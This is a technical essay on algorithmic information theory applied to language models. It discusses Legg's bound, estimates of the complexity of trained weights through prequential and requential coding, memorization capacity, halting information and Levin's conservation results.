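Legg treats a constructive theory of prediction as, in effect, a description of a prediction algorithm, and concludes that any such theory must be complex if the algorithm is powerful. "Train a large network on a large corpus" is a short theory of how to obtain a predictor, but it describes a particular predictor only if it includes the corpus, and then it is no longer short. Legg's conclusion therefore holds for theories in his sense, while a short and useful account of how to build predictors remains possible.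 He also expected the development of very general predictors to become "mainly an experimental endeavour" because the theories would be too complex to analyze, which is a fair description of how people now build language models.

Even the predictor that Legg constructed to match his bound has only a short routine, combined with one very long number, h. A trained model has the same form, with a short formula and a long list of weights. An ordinary program computes those weights from the data, but no program can compute h from n.

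## How much information is in the code and how much in the weights

The example with round numbers assumed training code of 10^5 bits and a trained model of 10^11 bits. Both figures are close to those of real systems, but the first is much easier to establish. We can count the characters in a program, but the available methods for measuring what a network has learned give only upper bounds or estimates of K.

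### The length of the code

Karpathy's microgpt has 200 lines. At roughly 40 characters a line, that is 8 kilobytes, or 64,000 bits. The two main files of nanoGPT, at about 300 lines each, come to 24 kilobytes, or about 190,000 bits. The 8,000 lines of nanochat come to about 2.6 million bits. These are upper bounds on the complexity of the code. A file compressor would typically shrink such files to a third or a quarter of their size.

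The files also leave a lot out. An omitted part is only a convenience, and doesn't matter for K, if something much shorter could replace it without changing the trained model's predictions, however slowly the replacement ran.

By this test, libraries and compilers are mostly convenience. PyTorch is enormous, but microgpt trains the same general kind of network without it. Most of PyTorch exists to make training fast, support many kinds of hardware, and offer types of network that a given script never uses. A slow replacement would have to round numbers the same way to get exactly the same weights, but the rules for rounding are short.

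Tuned settings, such as the number of layers and the size of each weight adjustment, contain very little information. Fifty settings of 20 bits each take 1,000 bits. Finding good settings may require thousands of expensive training runs, but picking the best of even a million runs adds at most 20 bits, because a 20-bit number is enough to identify the chosen run.

Data filtering can add more information. A rule that drops every page shorter than 100 words adds only the length of the rule. But many filters are trained models, and the examples people labeled to train them also add information. If people chose pages individually, their choices could add as much as one bit per page, or a billion bits for a billion pages.

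Reinforcement-learning environments are programs that give a model tasks and score its attempts. Training then adjusts the weights according to the scores. The problem statements, reference answers and tests in an environment all count as information, and so does any existing software that a task asks the model to fix. We can count an environment as code or as data without changing the total, because the bound on K(M) adds the two.

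Even if we generously allow ten million lines of code for all this, they would take about 3 × 10^9 bits uncompressed, or 3% of the 10^11 bits assumed for the trained model.

### Why the weights file overstates the content

Multiplying the number of weights in a trained model by the number of bits that store each one gives an upper bound on the information in the weights, but this bound is often very loose.

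We can show this directly for microgpt. Python stores each number in 64 bits, so the 4,192 weights take about 268,000 bits. But the script can recompute them from the thousand or so names it trained on. The names average about seven symbols, counting the end marker, and each symbol is one of 27, which takes about 4.75 bits to store, so the names take about 33,000 bits. Together, the names, the 64,000-bit script and a short random seed take under 100,000 bits, so the weights file is more than two and a half times as long as a program that reproduces it exactly.

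Much of a weights file has little effect on the predictions. Engineers routinely round weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 with little loss of accuracy. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) lists several such methods and concludes that a network's true complexity can be much smaller than one would expect from its parameter count.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One network classified 92.9% of new images correctly, and its weights took more than 428 million bits at 32 bits per weight. The best published method for shrinking such a network reduced this to about 14 million bits. Another method trains only 2,900 numbers, which give a position in a randomly chosen slice of the space of all possible weights.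 A short seed generates the slice, so the network takes 92,800 bits, but its accuracy is 70%.

Counting only the nonzero weights would underestimate the information in a network, because each one carries information in its position as well as in its value. In a network with billions of possible connections, specifying which one is in use can take 30 bits or more. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store weights at a fixed precision. He proves that the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function, measured in units of that precision, approaches K/log₂K as the function's complexity K grows. The logarithm comes from the information in the weights' positions.

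Musat's theorem is about the smallest network that computes a given function, but ordinary training may not find that network. Shaw and colleagues built a compact network by hand for an algorithmic task and found that standard training from random starting weights did not find a comparably simple solution.

### Prequential coding

We can measure how many bits it takes to send someone everything they need to recreate the weights, instead of compressing the finished weights. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a long text. Both have the same training code and random seed, and their computers do arithmetic identically.

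Alice runs the untrained network to get a probability for each possible first token. If the network gives the actual token a probability of p, a standard compression method can send it in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Bob has the same untrained network, so he can decode the message. Both then train their copies on this token, which leaves them with identical, slightly better networks, and Alice uses hers to encode the next token. They repeat this to the end of the text.

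The total number of bits Alice sends is the prequential code length. It equals the sum of the losses during training, provided each loss comes from a token the network has not yet trained on. At the end Bob has both the text and the trained network, although Alice sent no weights.

To estimate how much of the message describes the network, we subtract the number of bits Alice would have sent if Bob had had the finished network from the beginning. Suppose a text has 4,000 tokens, and the average loss is 10 bits per token over the first thousand, then 5, 4 and 3 over each thousand after that. Alice sends 22,000 bits. If the finished network needs 3 bits per token, she would have sent 12,000 bits to a Bob who already had it, so the estimate for the network is the remaining 10,000 bits. On a graph of loss against tokens, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

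For coin tosses, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. For a text that repeats one word, the loss falls almost at once, so the area is small. The area is large when the loss keeps falling over a lot of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines simplicity in these terms, calling a model simple if a network can learn it from a few examples.

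The method gives a much lower figure for microgpt than recomputing the weights did. The loss starts at about 3.3 nats and ends at about 2.37, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Even if the loss had stayed at its starting level throughout the 7,000 symbols of training, the area would be only about 9,400 bits, or roughly two bits per weight.

The statistician Dawid proposed the prequential approach in 1984, and Blier and Ollivier applied it to deep networks. To save computation, they retrained the network only at chosen points and encoded the data between those points in blocks. In their setting, Bob already has the CIFAR-10 photographs and needs only the labels, which take 166,000 bits to send without a network. The prequential code took 45,300 bits for the labels and a 93% accurate network together, less than one nine-thousandth of the 428 million bits that the weights took at 32 bits each.

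The figure of 45,300 bits is an upper bound on the complexity of the labels and network together, given the photographs and the training code. Without the photographs, that complexity could be far higher. The figure also depends on how well the training procedure works with little data. The best network needed 5,000 images before its running total fell below the number of bits needed to send the labels directly.

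Marty and colleagues tested whether this measure predicts what networks learn. They trained networks to tell whether a colored handwritten digit was above or below five. In one setup, the color was an easier but less reliable clue than the shape. A complicated clue is worth using only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe, and the savings grow with the amount of data. Marty and colleagues used the code lengths to calculate how much data should make a network switch from one clue to another. The predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments.

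### What the area measures

Alice uses every bit she sends to encode data and none to describe the weights, so it isn't obvious that the area is the length of any description of the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly settles this with a proof.

They consider all the weights that a training procedure could have produced from the same inputs with different labels. A code for these weights can give shorter descriptions to the more likely ones. They define the regret as the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on its training data, and prove that it is on average at least the length of the trained weights in this code. When training includes random choices, the bits that only record those choices do not count toward this length.

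The theorem requires the finished network to fit its training labels well enough to give them at least as high a probability as someone could who knew only the weights and how training produces them. Yang and colleagues cannot check this condition directly for real networks. Across the 540 networks they trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of about 0.92 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. On CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks, all of which had fitted their training data badly, had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a length.

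The code in the theorem also requires knowing how likely each possible set of labels is, which nobody knows for real data. So the theorem gives the area a meaning but doesn't provide a program that prints the weights. Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work and point out that the assumption of a close fit may hold less well in large-scale training.

### Requential coding

A second method, which Finzi and colleagues call requential coding, produces an actual description of a network. It relies on the fact that a network can learn English about as well from one text as from another of the same kind.

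Alice first trains a network, the teacher, on the real data and keeps copies from different stages of training. She and Bob then each start with an identical untrained network, the student. At each step, the teacher generates a random token, Alice tells Bob which one it is, and both train their students on it. Because any random sample from the teacher will do, Alice and Bob can use a shared source of random numbers to shorten the message. It then takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions, a measure of how much they differ.

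For example, suppose the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.53 bits, whereas sending a specific token using the student's probabilities would take one bit. If the teacher and student give the same probabilities, the divergence is zero, even if the next token is very hard to predict. Alice therefore uses bits to convey what the student has yet to learn, and almost none to convey the randomness of the text. Each step adds a small overhead, which becomes negligible when each step covers many tokens.

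Bob replays these steps and ends up with the trained student. Together, the message, the training code and the seed form a program that prints the student's weights, so their combined length is an upper bound on the student's complexity. The bound applies to the student, whose predictions may differ from the teacher's. Finzi and colleagues found in experiments that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two usually ranked datasets similarly. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long to run.

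### Epiplexity of text, chess and images

These methods measure a particular network. Finzi and colleagues use them to estimate a property of the data, which they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Take all programs that assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T. For each program P, add its length to the number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities, and choose the program with the lowest expected total:

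|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of this program is the epiplexity of X. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that the best program still cannot predict. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a tiny one that assigns every outcome equal probability. The output of a good cryptographic random number generator also has almost none, because it cannot be distinguished from coin tosses within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues also study data generated by simple rules, which can have high epiplexity.

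They used requential coding to compare three kinds of natural data (web text, records of chess games, and small grayscale images), training networks of up to 160 million weights on 5 billion tokens of each. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three.

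This ranking fits the observation that training on text gives networks far more abilities that carry over to many other tasks than training on images does. The match doesn't prove that epiplexity is the reason for the difference. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network can extract, and that this structure may be useless for a given task.

### A trillion tokens of text

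For datasets too large to experiment on, Finzi and colleagues use scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. A network with N weights trained on D tokens has a loss of about

E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term is the cost of having a network of limited size, and the third is the cost of having limited data. If the network is extremely large, the second term vanishes, and the area between the loss curve and its final level works out as

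β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known fit for language in 2022 with their model Chinchilla. Finzi and colleagues give its values as β = 0.285, D₀ = 1.49 × 10^9 tokens and E = 1.69 nats. For D = 10^12 tokens, the loss averages 0.219 nats above E over training and ends 0.156 nats above it. The difference is about 0.062 nats, or 0.09 bits, per token. Over 10^12 tokens, this adds up to 6.2 × 10^10 nats (9 × 10^10 bits, or about 11 gigabytes).

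This is close to the assumed 10^11 bits, and nearly half a million times the length of nanoGPT's two main files. Encoding the trillion tokens with the finished network would take about 2.7 × 10^12 bits, so the network accounts for only about 3% of the total information in the text.

The calculation could easily be off by a factor of several, because it assumes a network of unlimited size and extends a formula beyond the range of the training runs it was based on. It also uses the prequential estimate, which tends to be larger than the requential one. Training on ten times as many tokens would multiply the result by about five. But even if the true figure were a hundred times smaller, the network would still contain thousands of times as much information as the training code.

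### Memorized data

A network can also store passages that don't help it predict anything else. These count toward K(M), because any program that makes the same predictions must contain them, but the area under the loss curve may not include them.

A large enough network can learn 50,000 random labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly. Anyone with the photographs can then recover the labels by running the network, so it must contain nearly all of their 166,000 bits. But training never improves its predictions of labels it hasn't seen. The area is therefore about zero if we measure the final loss on new data, and about 166,000 bits if we measure it on the training data. Yang and colleagues use the training data. Finzi and colleagues generally use new data, and argue that the two losses are nearly the same when a network sees each example only once, as in most of their experiments.

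In their 2025 paper *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained small language models, with at most about 20 million weights, on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorize them. As the number of strings increased, the amount each model stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision held no retrievable information.

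If the same rate holds for much larger models, a model with 70 billion weights could memorize at most about 2.5 × 10^11 bits. Its file, at 16 bits per weight, takes up 1.1 × 10^12 bits. A model trained on ordinary text may use only part of its capacity to memorize passages. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorizes less of each example and relies more on general patterns.

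Memorized random strings are a rare case in which we can put a lower bound on K. If the strings come from real coin tosses, they almost certainly have no short description, so neither does a network that reproduces them. If they come from a pseudorandom generator, as is usual on computers, a short program can regenerate the strings and repeat the training to recreate the network. The measured capacity would be the same, but the network's complexity would be tiny.

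### Language models as compressors

Any model that predicts text can be used to compress it, with the same coding method Alice and Bob used. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) reports that the 70-billion-weight version of Chinchilla reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 8% of its original size. The common compression program gzip reduces it to about 32%.

These figures assume that the recipient already has the model. At 16 bits per weight, Chinchilla is 140 gigabytes, so the compressed text and the model together are about 140 times the size of the original gigabyte. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so some of the text may already be in the weights. Delétang and colleagues report the result both with and without the weights, and gzip compresses far better than Chinchilla when the weights are included.

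The weights only need to be counted once, however, so the savings on a large enough text can offset their size. If Chinchilla saves 24% of a text's original size compared with gzip, the savings equal its 140 gigabytes of weights after about 580 gigabytes of similar text. A trillion tokens of English is around 4,000 gigabytes.

Prequential coding doesn't add the size of the weights to the total because it never sends them. By the scaling-law calculation, the receiver could recover both the trillion tokens and the network from about 2.75 × 10^12 bits, or 340 gigabytes, plus a few kilobytes of training code. That is about 9% of the original size, counting everything except the standard software that both sides run. So language models do compress their training data, and the result for one gigabyte mainly shows that the savings on that much text are too small to offset the size of such a large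 model.

### Why K itself stays unknown

The size of the weights file, the full prequential code length and the requential code length are all upper bounds on K(M), once we add the training code and any data the recipient already has. Each total is the length of a program that outputs the model.

The area under the loss curve is the difference between two upper bounds, so it is not itself a bound in this sense. Suppose the text and network together have a true complexity of 100 bits, and the text has a complexity of 90 bits given the network, so the network accounts for 10. If our methods give upper bounds of 105 and 104 bits, the difference is 1, which is far too low. Other errors would make it too high.

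Estimates of epiplexity have a similar weakness. Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks, so the total length they find can't be below the true minimum. But a program with a shorter total might have a longer or shorter model, so their estimate of epiplexity could be too high or too low.

Further measurement would not establish a high lower bound on K. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every consistent formal system has a limit L and cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. So nobody can prove that the weights of a large language model have a complexity of even a million bits, though almost all strings of that length do.

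A much shorter program for the same model might therefore exist. Finzi and colleagues mention that, with vastly more computation, simple programs might model natural data by simulating the laws of physics that ultimately produced the data. The figure of 10^11 bits describes what known training methods extract from text with feasible computation, and it is not a proven minimum for a program that predicts text equally well.

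## Whether data can supply the information that the proof demands

By Legg's bound, every predictor in P_n has a complexity of at least about n. The converse is false, because a predictor can be that complex and still fail on very simple sequences. Even if a trained network is complex enough to satisfy the bound, whether it belongs to P_n depends on which bits it contains and what it can compute from them.

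### Complexity that adds no power

If a predictor that always guesses 0 is given a table of a million coin tosses, it can read out the table for its first million guesses and then guess 0 forever. Its complexity is now about a million bits, because anyone who runs it can recover the tosses. But it learns exactly the same sequences as before, those that end in an unbroken run of 0s. It still cannot learn 1111…, which a tiny program can print. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the same point in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), remarking that swallowing "a bucket of random bits" also raises one's Kolmogorov complexity.

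A frozen language model can have far more useful contents and still fail, because its predictions depend only on the last w symbols. One sequence that defeats it repeats a block of w + 1 zeros followed by a one, which gives 0000100001… when w is 3. As with the growing runs of 0s, the window contains only 0s both before the last 0 of a block and before the 1. The model therefore makes the same prediction at both points and gets at least one wrong in every block. For a window of a million symbols, a program that prints the sequence needs a short loop and about 20 bits for the number w.

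Most users would accept an error rate of one in a million, but the frozen model does much worse on other simple patterns. It gets every symbol of its diagonal sequence wrong. Each symbol of that sequence depends only on the w symbols before it, and the window can be filled in only finitely many ways, so the sequence eventually repeats one block forever. Legg's short predictor for repeating blocks therefore learns it. The model has such a sequence whatever its weights are, so better training data cannot prevent the failure.

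Yudkowsky discusses a bound on halting that resembles Legg's. If a program correctly decides whether each program up to some size halts, that size can be at most a small constant larger than the deciding program's own size. Yudkowsky stresses that this is an upper limit and that almost all programs fall far below it. He expects that an abstract machine with 500 internal states would come nowhere near deciding halting for all machines of up to 500 states, and says he would "drop dead of shock" if one managed it for 50. Legg's matching predictor comes close to the limit for prediction only because nearly all of its bits encode a very special number, h.

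### Which bits would be enough

Legg's predictor uses h, the number of programs of at most n bits that write forever, to decide how long to wait for them. It needs only a time limit that is eventually long enough for each of these programs to write its next symbol. Any program that computes such a limit could replace h, but by Legg's bound that program can't be much shorter than n bits either.

Suppose the predictor uses a value for h given by a document in the training data. If the value is too high, the predictor will at some point wait forever for programs that have stalled, so it will no longer be a predictor. If the value is too low, the predictor always answers, but it may stop waiting before the slowest programs respond, and then it may keep making errors forever. Running the programs cannot reveal either mistake with certainty, because a program that has stopped writing might resume,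 and one that is still writing might stall later.

It is less clear whether every predictor in P_n must contain halting information. Legg's theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns only the predictor's length. Halting information fits Legg's description of the special information that the hardest single sequences require, but his proof doesn't show that only halting information fits it.

If we drop the limit n, we can ask what a predictor would need to learn every computable sequence. No program can learn them all, so the predictor must consult an oracle, an imagined source of answers that no program could compute. An oracle that solved the halting problem would be enough. *Covering the recursive sets* (Kjos-Hanssen, Stephan and Terwijn, 2017) discusses weaker oracles that are also enough.

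One kind of oracle fills gaps in a program's output. Suppose a program is meant to return the kth symbol of a sequence for any k, but runs forever for some values of k. The oracle gives a 0 or a 1 for every k, which matches the program's answer if there is one and can be either symbol otherwise. This turns a list of all programs into a list of complete sequences that includes every computable one. A predictor can then go down this list as Legg's predictor goes down the list of primitive recursive programs, and its errors eventually stop. The oracle doesn't show which of its answers fill gaps, and some oracles of this kind cannot solve the halting problem.

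Even so, Levin proved in *Forbidden Information* that their answers contain a great deal of information about which programs halt. He uses mutual information, K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), which is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together instead of separately. A table that fills the gaps for all inputs of n bits shares nearly n bits with the opening digits of a number that encodes which programs halt. Extracting these bits also requires knowing the table's complexity, which no program can compute in general. A gap-filling oracle can therefore contain the information without being able to solve the halting problem.

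But Levin's theorem doesn't cover every possible predictor. Kjos-Hanssen and colleagues point out that some oracles can list all computable sequences but cannot fill all the gaps. The oracle results also place no limit on n, while a member of P_n is an ordinary program that only has to learn sequences of complexity up to n. Legg proved that a member of P_n needs about n bits, and that about n bits of halting information are enough. Levin's theorem suggests that the necessary bits must be halting information, but neither theorem proves it.

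### Learning halting facts by observation

A corpus could in principle contain h, or a long list of programs, each correctly labeled as halting or not. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes on or off to reveal whether each program halts. An observer who cannot already answer these questions can't tell from the light alone that its answers are true. Yudkowsky concludes that to learn from the light, the observer would have to be built to trust it, and the light would have to happen to be right. He adds that in a universe that a program could simulate, no light would answer every halting question correctly.

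Yudkowsky argues that a program with unlimited memory could learn nothing from a checkable message in the sky, such as a proof that a certain program never halts, that it could not have worked out alone. It could generate every possible message up to a given length, along with its own reaction to each one, and so find any proof it would have accepted from the sky. It has to take any message it can't check on trust.

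This argument assumes unlimited computation. A real system cannot feasibly search through all possible messages, so a proof that someone else has found can be extremely valuable.

Yudkowsky's argument is also about justified knowledge, whereas a predictor only has to be right to belong to P_n. A predictor containing the correct value of h belongs to P_n even if the number got there by accident. Training code shifts the weights toward whatever predicts the text, without checking whether the text is true. So the argument doesn't rule out that data could supply the necessary bits, but it implies that the learner could not confirm them by proof.

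Evidence short of proof might still persuade people. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens selling sealed boxes that they say can solve the halting problem. Scientists test a sample every way they can and find nothing wrong, and many people are ready to buy. An AI that reasons by Solomonoff's method forbids the sale. The method gives zero probability to anything that no program can generate, so the AI attributes the box's perfect record to chance. Dai concludes that Solomonoff's method does not fully capture our intuitive idea of induction, but he leaves open whether the intuition is at fault.

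The scientists could test only some of the box's answers. If the box outputs that a program halts, they can confirm this by running the program, provided it stops soon enough. If the box outputs that a program runs forever, they would see the error if the program stopped, but would need a proof to confirm the answer. The buyers would assume that a box with a good record on questions people can check is also right about the rest. We trust ordinary instruments in much the same way, so Yudkowsky's requirement of built-in faith seems too strong. But the boxes in the story work by assumption, which leaves open whether anything in the physical world could work like that.

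### Conservation of information

Something that no program can produce may still be obtainable in another way. As Levin notes, no program can generate arbitrarily long strings that can't be compressed to half their length, but a set of dice does so easily. Dice work because almost any string has this property. They don't help find one particular string, such as the digits of h, because the chance of guessing k of its bits correctly is 2^−k.

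Levin's conservation inequalities generalize this. Running a program on x can increase the information x has about y only by an amount that depends on the program's complexity. Adding random bits to x has at most about a 2^−k chance of contributing k bits of information about y, and doing both doesn't help. A program with access to coin tosses therefore has only about a 2^−n chance, up to a small factor, of filling all the gaps for inputs of n bits.

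These inequalities apply to training, which runs a program on a corpus and a random seed. The trained model can contain little more halting information than the corpus did. In the example with round numbers, the training code could add at most about 10^5 bits, however long it ran. A million coin tosses in the corpus could be as complex as h for programs of a million bits, but they would almost certainly contain no information about h.

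Any large amount of halting information in the model must therefore have been in the corpus, which came from people, instruments and other physical processes. Mathematicians could be a source of this information if, as Kurt Gödel thought possible, they kept recognizing new axioms and could in this way settle every clearly posed yes-or-no question in mathematics. Levin rejects this possibility based on what he calls the Independence Postulate.

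Suppose a mathematical statement of n bits defines a sequence X, and someone can locate a sequence Y in the physical world with k bits of instructions, such as an internet address. According to the postulate, X and Y share fewer than n + k + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. For example, if it takes 1,000 bits to define the sequence that records which programs halt, and 10,000 bits to specify where to find a certain collection of web pages, the postulate implies that the collection contains at most about 11,000 bits of halting information, even if it has trillions of tokens.

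*Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies the same reasoning to an entire mathematical library, whose contents would share a negligible amount of information with the list of all true statements of arithmetic. If the library's theorems all follow from a short list of axioms, a short program that works through every possible proof will eventually print them all. However many theorems there are, they then contain hardly any information about arithmetic beyond what the axioms provide.

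The conservation inequalities are theorems, but the Independence Postulate is a claim about the physical world. Levin calls it "an unprovable postulate" and compares it to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. He argues that we explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, using deterministic and random models, and that neither kind of model can increase information about a chosen target. A process that did supply such information would have to be elementary, with no further explanation, and Levin concedes that nobody can rule out such a process.

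In *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, Bienvenu and Porter (2014) extend Levin's theorem to a wide range of other mathematical objects. They treat the postulate separately, and say that judging it would take an extended philosophical discussion. The postulate is a sensible working assumption, since no known physical process seems to violate it. However, the boxes in Dai's story would refute it if they worked.

If the postulate is true, and if members of P_n need about n bits of halting information, then for very large n nobody could obtain a member of P_n from any corpus. The first condition is a claim about physics. Levin's theorem suggests the second but does not prove it.

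### Storing a finite stretch of halting facts

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, reaches a firmer conclusion without any assumption about physics. Lu groups yes-or-no tasks into levels of computability, each consisting of all the tasks that programs can decide with a given resource, such as an oracle. The lowest level contains the tasks that programs can decide without an oracle, and the halting problem belongs to a higher level.

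Lu proves that a fixed finite file, whatever its source, cannot raise a system to a higher level. The proof copies the file into the program. The enlarged program gives the same answers without the separate file, so the system can decide only tasks that were already within its level. A corpus and a set of weights are both finite files, so no finite amount of training data can produce a self-contained program that decides halting for all programs.

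This doesn't rule out membership of P_n for any particular n. Each of Legg's matching predictors is an ordinary program with the right value of h written into it. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, h fits into 1,001 bits, about the size of a sentence or two of text. Lu's result means that no single file can work for every n, which the diagonal argument had already shown for predictors.

Lu also mentions two situations that the result doesn't cover. A series of files, one for each input length, may encode something that no program can compute. A system that can keep questioning a teacher may get more than any finite transcript of the answers could give it. The files and the teacher each count as an additional resource. If that resource is computable, the system remains at its original level.

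A finite list of halting facts can therefore be stored, but something has to supply it. Mathematicians can settle small cases by proof. One way to decide halting for all machines with a given number of states is to find the longest time that any of them runs before stopping, a version of the busy beaver number. Any machine that runs longer than that never stops. Yudkowsky guessed that a civilization with unlimited space and time might agree on the busy beaver number for 15 or perhaps 20 states, but surely not for 100.

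Ordinary training data consists mostly of things like vocabulary, grammar, facts about people and places, and common ways of writing code. These can make a model complex enough that Legg's bound no longer excludes it from P_n for n up to many billions. But the model can't learn from them how long to wait for a slow program, and even if it could, a frozen model with a fixed window would still be outside P_n.

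## Why practical predictors are large even where a short program would do

A short predictor can also avoid Legg's bound without outside data. Legg proved in Lemma 6.2 that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program writes the nth symbol within 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. These sequences can be arbitrarily complex.

The time limit excludes almost nothing that anyone would call a pattern. A program can find the millionth binary digit of π in far fewer than 2^1,000,000 steps. Even a program that spends 2^1,000 steps on every symbol meets the limit, because 2^n exceeds its total running time soon after the first thousand symbols.

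### A short predictor for everything that is quick enough

After seeing n symbols, Legg's short predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs whose output begins with those n symbols and continues for at least one more. From these, it picks the first in a fixed ordering that puts shorter programs before longer ones, and predicts the next symbol that program wrote. If no program fits, it predicts 1.

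The predictor that matches Legg's bound contains the number h, which determines how long it waits for slow programs. The short predictor instead calculates a deadline from the number of symbols it has read. It misses programs that are too slow, but the lemma covers only sequences that have a program fast enough to meet the deadline.

Suppose the shortest program that meets the time limit is 1,000 bits long. Once the predictor has seen enough symbols, this program is always among those that fit. As with the predictor for primitive recursive sequences, each error then eliminates a program earlier in the ordering. Fewer than 2^1,001 programs come earlier, so the predictor eventually stops making errors.

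After 100 symbols, the predictor must run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, so a single guess takes about 2^202 steps, or 6 × 10^60. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need more than 10^25 times the age of the universe to finish. The next guess takes four times as long. The predictor doesn't run any 1,000-bit program until it has received 1,000 symbols, by which time each guess takes about 2^2,002 steps.

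The lemma is consistent with the bound because the short predictor has a diagonal sequence too. Computing the nth symbol of that sequence requires running the predictor, which takes about 2^(2n) steps and so exceeds the 2^n limit. Legg notes that a faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^n), would also work. The new predictor could learn the old diagonal sequence, but its own diagonal sequence would take even longer to compute. A sequence that requires a complex predictor must therefore take too long to compute within any simple limit of this kind, and Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute".

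So the bound gives no reason for a predictor of ordinary material to be large. Practical predictors are large because of the errors a predictor makes before it has learned a sequence and the time it takes to make a guess, both of which Legg's definition ignores.

### The cost of learning from nothing

Legg's short predictor for repeating blocks can learn a sequence that repeats the same 1,000 coin tosses forever, but it has nothing to copy during the first block, so it gets about 500 symbols wrong. No predictor without information about the block can do better on average. A predictor that stores the block makes no errors but is about 1,000 bits longer. Both learn the sequence by Legg's definition, but only the longer one is useful to someone who needs to predict the first hundred symbols.

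Solomonoff's method has a general guarantee of this kind. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, that program starts with a weight of 2^−1,000 and keeps that weight because its predictions are always right. The probability that the method gives to the whole sequence therefore never falls below 2^−1,000, so its total loss is at most 1,000 bits. Each error adds at least one bit of loss, since the correct symbol must have had a probability of 1/2 or less. The method therefore makes at most 1,000 errors, whereas the argument for Legg's short predictor allowed up to 2^1,001. If the source is random, the limit applies to the loss beyond that of someone who knows the source's true probabilities.

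Earlier data can lower this limit. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, when the method is given background data, the K(source) term becomes K(source|data). Suppose the data are a library of a million blocks of 1,000 tosses each, and the source repeats one of them. Specifying which one takes about 20 bits, so the limit falls from 1,000 bits to about 20 plus a constant. A simple way to get a similar result is to predict each toss by majority vote among the blocks that match the tosses so far. Every error eliminates at least half of those blocks, so there can be at most 19 errors.

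The library takes a billion bits to store and saves only 980 bits on one sequence, but the savings add up, as they do when a language model is used as a compressor. After about a million such sequences, they equal the size of the library. A widely used language model is in this position because it processes a great many short texts and its users want good answers from the first line.

The limit is slightly different when the data are the start of the sequence being predicted. After n symbols, the future excess loss is at most K(source|past symbols) + K(n) bits, up to a constant. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* gives the example of an endlessly repeating image that takes a million bits to describe. The limit on total loss allows about a million errors, but after the first image the limit on future loss allows only a small constant number.

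The K(n) term is awkward because a predictor shouldn't do worse merely because the number of symbols it has seen is hard to describe. The term can add about 50 bits when n is around a trillion. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* calls it a blemish, but notes that K(n) can still be exponentially smaller than the limit on total loss. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, replace K(n) with a term that depends on how untypical the past symbols are of the source. They also use a version of conditional complexity that cannot rise as more data arrive.

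### A similar limit for neural networks

No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but Bushnaq (2025) derives a similar limit for neural networks in *From SLT to AIT*. The learner starts by treating all weight settings within some range as equally likely. It then raises the probability of settings that have predicted well so far, and predicts with an average of all the settings, weighted by probability.

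Pick any one setting that predicts well. Suppose that a fraction 2^−C of all settings give almost the same probabilities on every possible input, differing by at most ε when we measure the loss in bits. Over N predictions, the learner's total expected loss is then at most

C + Nε + the loss of the chosen setting.

C plays the same role as program length in Solomonoff's method. If one setting in 2^1,000 is close enough to the chosen one, C is 1,000 bits. With 10,000 predictions and a tolerance of 0.01 bits per prediction, the middle term adds another 100 bits. The limit holds even if later inputs don't resemble earlier ones, such as when a network learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors.

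Bushnaq also proves a version for programs with limited time and memory. A learner that averages over all such programs does as well as the best of them, apart from an added loss equal to that program's length. This guarantee is weak if no efficient program predicts the data well. Bushnaq thinks some problems probably have no efficient predictor, and says he doesn't know why so many real problems have one.

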